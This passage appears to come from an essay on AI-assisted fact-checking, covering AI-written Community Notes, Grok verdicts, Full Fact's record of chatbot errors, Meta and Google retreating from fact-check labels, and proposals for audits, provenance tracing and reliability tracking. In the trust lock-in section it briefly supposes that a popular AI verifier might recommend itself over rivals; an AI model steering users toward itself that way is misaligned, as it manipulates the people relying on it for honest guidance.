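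*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) gives some idea of the quality of AI-written notes. In its field test, 13.07% of an AI writer's notes won enough approval from raters to be shown, compared with 18.02% of human notes. The comparison is unfair to the AI because it had to submit its notes later, and the system penalises notes with few ratings. The AI still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers. Both results can be true if a minority of successful people write a large share of the human notes.

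This arrangement suits X because volunteers rate notes without pay, and an author who dislikes a note has no X employee to blame. Readers also benefit because they can see the reason for a correction and follow the link. But AI can draft notes much faster than volunteers can rate them, so the volunteers' attention limits how far the system can grow.

Notes can also mislead readers in the way that Pennycook and colleagues found. A note normally corrects a post or adds missing context, and a post that contributors have checked and found accurate gets no mark. Readers may therefore assume that a false quotation without a note has passed a check when nobody has examined it.

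### Asking Grok

Readers on X can ask for a verdict on a post by tagging Grok, often with the words "is this true?", and it usually replies in seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and another AI assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Some of these requests were meant to mock whoever wrote the post.

In the same paper's test on 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the three fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Because the fact-checkers disagreed so often, the result is weak evidence of how often Grok was right. Grok 3 is also an old model now.

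*Asking Grok* (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok. According to the summary in *Fact-check?*, the posts people asked about overlapped little with those that received Community Notes, and the chatbot's answers often reached only small audiences. A correct answer may therefore help the person who asked while most readers of the post never see it. For X, a public chatbot that checks posts also gives people a reason to stay on the site and use its AI.

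### Chatbots on live claims

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested chatbots on claims that were still circulating. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Google's Gemini a neutral question just before publishing each fact-check, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

Most involved pictures or videos, but several concerned who had said what:

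- Grok claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass".
- Gemini 2.5 Flash attributed to City of York Council statements about flag displays that the council had not published.
- Grok denied that the political party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales, although it had.
- Grok accepted an AI-generated video of the British politician Keir Starmer answering criticism as real.

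The first two are hallucinated attributions, and the third is a false alarm. The fourth would give anyone who transcribed the video a false quotation that appears to come from a primary source.

Full Fact's list can't be turned into an error rate, because it doesn't give the number of correct answers and some of its 39 entries cover several chatbots. But the list shows that fact-checkers' articles can change chatbots' answers. After publication, Grok withdrew the Mamdani quotation, though it then denied that he was mayor of New York. In other cases the chatbots corrected themselves, citing Full Fact, so part of their later accuracy depended on people's work.

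OpenAI and Google disputed Full Fact's method, and X did not comment. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the images and videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when published fact-checks may have been available to Gemini, so the retest can't show what users would have seen while the claims were new.

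### Meta and Google step back

Two large companies have given professional fact-checks less prominence even as demand for quick verdicts has grown. Meta, which had paid outside fact-checkers since 2016, announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States and move to user-written notes like X's. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Fact-checkers replied that they had only rated posts, and that Meta had decided what to do about those posts.

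Fact-checkers can add code called ClaimReview to an article, stating the claim, who made it and the verdict. Google used to display this information in search results, but in June 2025 it announced that it would drop this feature and several others that it said people seldom used. The articles could still appear in the results, but readers had to open them to find the verdict.

Both companies had reasons other than cost. A label that half the audience considers biased may not persuade the people it is meant for, and an unused feature clutters a page. Neither reason shows that the verdicts were wrong, and the changes also spared the companies work and complaints. If fewer organisations can afford to check claims as a result, chatbots will have fewer fact-checks to draw on.

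### Remedies and their weaknesses

Publishing error rates would let readers judge a label for themselves. For quotations, an issuer would need to report misses and false alarms separately, because a label's reliability also depends on the base rate. TRUSTe's published 12% rejection rate sounds rigorous but gives neither error rate. Full Fact is developing a public benchmark for chatbots. The companies would not choose its questions, though they could still tune their systems to do well on it.

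Outside audits could find errors that no one complains about. An auditor could submit quotations known to be false, without warning the label's issuer, and count how many pass. The value of such an audit depends largely on who chooses the auditor and sets the terms. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) requires an independent audit of X's new measures on advertising and data. A board of national regulators had judged X's proposed audit measures insufficient, and the Commission clarified several points before approving the plan.

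A platform can also replace the badge with evidence, such as the quoted passage and a link to its source. The earlier experiments on evidence without a verdict support this, but most readers won't study a passage for every quotation. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, gives rough cost estimates in *Design Sketches* (2025). An AI-written note on one post might cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is cheap if thousands of people read it. Checking every sentence as one person reads would cost at least a dollar an hour, possibly far more, because 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page and five model calls of 1,000 tokens per sentence add up to 3 million tokens. It therefore makes sense to check a quotation once and share the result.

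Appeals help authors whose genuine quotations get a "false" label, especially if they can submit a missing source. Meta has committed to making it easier for EU Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. But authors have no reason to appeal against a label that wrongly favours them. An issuer that learned only from appeals would reduce its false alarms but could become steadily more lenient, so readers and the people quoted also need a way to challenge labels.

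Legal liability would make mistakes more costly, with side effects that depend on which mistakes the law punishes. Issuers may hesitate to reject anything if authors can sue over false alarms, and may stop labelling altogether if readers can sue over misses. The case against X suggests a narrower rule. The Commission held X responsible for misrepresenting its badge, not for every false post by a badge holder. An issuer could comply with such a rule by describing its check accurately.

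### Tracing claims and tracking speakers

Forethought also proposes tools that would make labels less necessary. With provenance tracing, a reader could select any claim and see where it came from. Software would split documents into individual claims, follow their citations back, infer links the writers left out, and estimate how reliable each source was. It would also look for sources that cite one another in a circle. For the line about counting, such a tool might show that the attributions to Stephen Ross in both medical journals trace back to a single article.

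Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but warns that errors could accumulate as one model's output feeds into the next. The tool would also be most useful once it covered many documents, which makes it hard to start. Forethought suggests beginning with smaller products, including a button that compares a citation with the passage it cites.

Reliability tracking software would collect a public figure's past statements, check factual claims against primary sources and predictions against events, and publish a score for each type. Forethought estimates that this would cost from cents to hundreds of dollars per person. Public figures could game the score by saying only safe things or deleting embarrassing posts, so the tracker would have to record deletions and reward interesting claims. Those with poor scores might sue or attack the tracker's credibility. To address both risks, Forethought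 proposes a transparent method that outsiders can audit.

Attribution errors would be especially harmful in such a tracker. A fabricated quotation could lower someone's score for a statement they never made, and everyone who consulted the score would be misled without seeing the quotation. The tracker would need to confirm the speaker, source and wording before assessing whether the statement was true.

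### Why trust may be harder to build than the tools

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that as AI takes over more research and software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong checking tools quickly, and the main difficulty will become getting people to trust the right ones. People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that others use, so a mediocre or biased verifier that becomes popular early could be hard to displace. It might even recommend itself over its rivals. Forethought calls this trust lock-in and considers it the central danger for tools that track misinformation.

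In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing which properties, such as factual accuracy, Claude, Gemini and GPT have each verified. Readers would then rely less on an author's reputation, because they could judge the work directly. But AI also makes poor work look polished, which makes readers rely more on reputation. The overall effect depends on whether AI gets better at checking work faster than it gets better at polishing it.

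A checklist supplied by the author has the same incentive problem as paid seals. Suppose a verifier passes a certain false quotation 10% of the time, and the author can run it repeatedly and publish only the best result. With five independent runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Real runs of one model tend to repeat the same verdict, but the author could also reword the request or switch models. Ticks from three models would give less protection than they appear to, because models often make the same mistakes. A reader would need to know who ran the check and whether the author had discarded any failed results.

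Under Cunningham's proposal, readers therefore place some of their trust in whoever runs the verifier instead of the author. To keep that trust justified, Forethought recommends open systems with records that outsiders can inspect. It also suggests that organisations with public-minded incentives but little money focus on evaluating existing tools, which costs less than building their own. Quotations are a promising place to start because an evaluator can compare a sample of verdicts with the original records. For disputes over how a quotation is used, the evaluator would also have to publish its reasoning, since readers who distrust the verifier could reasonably distrust an unexplained verdict from the evaluator too.
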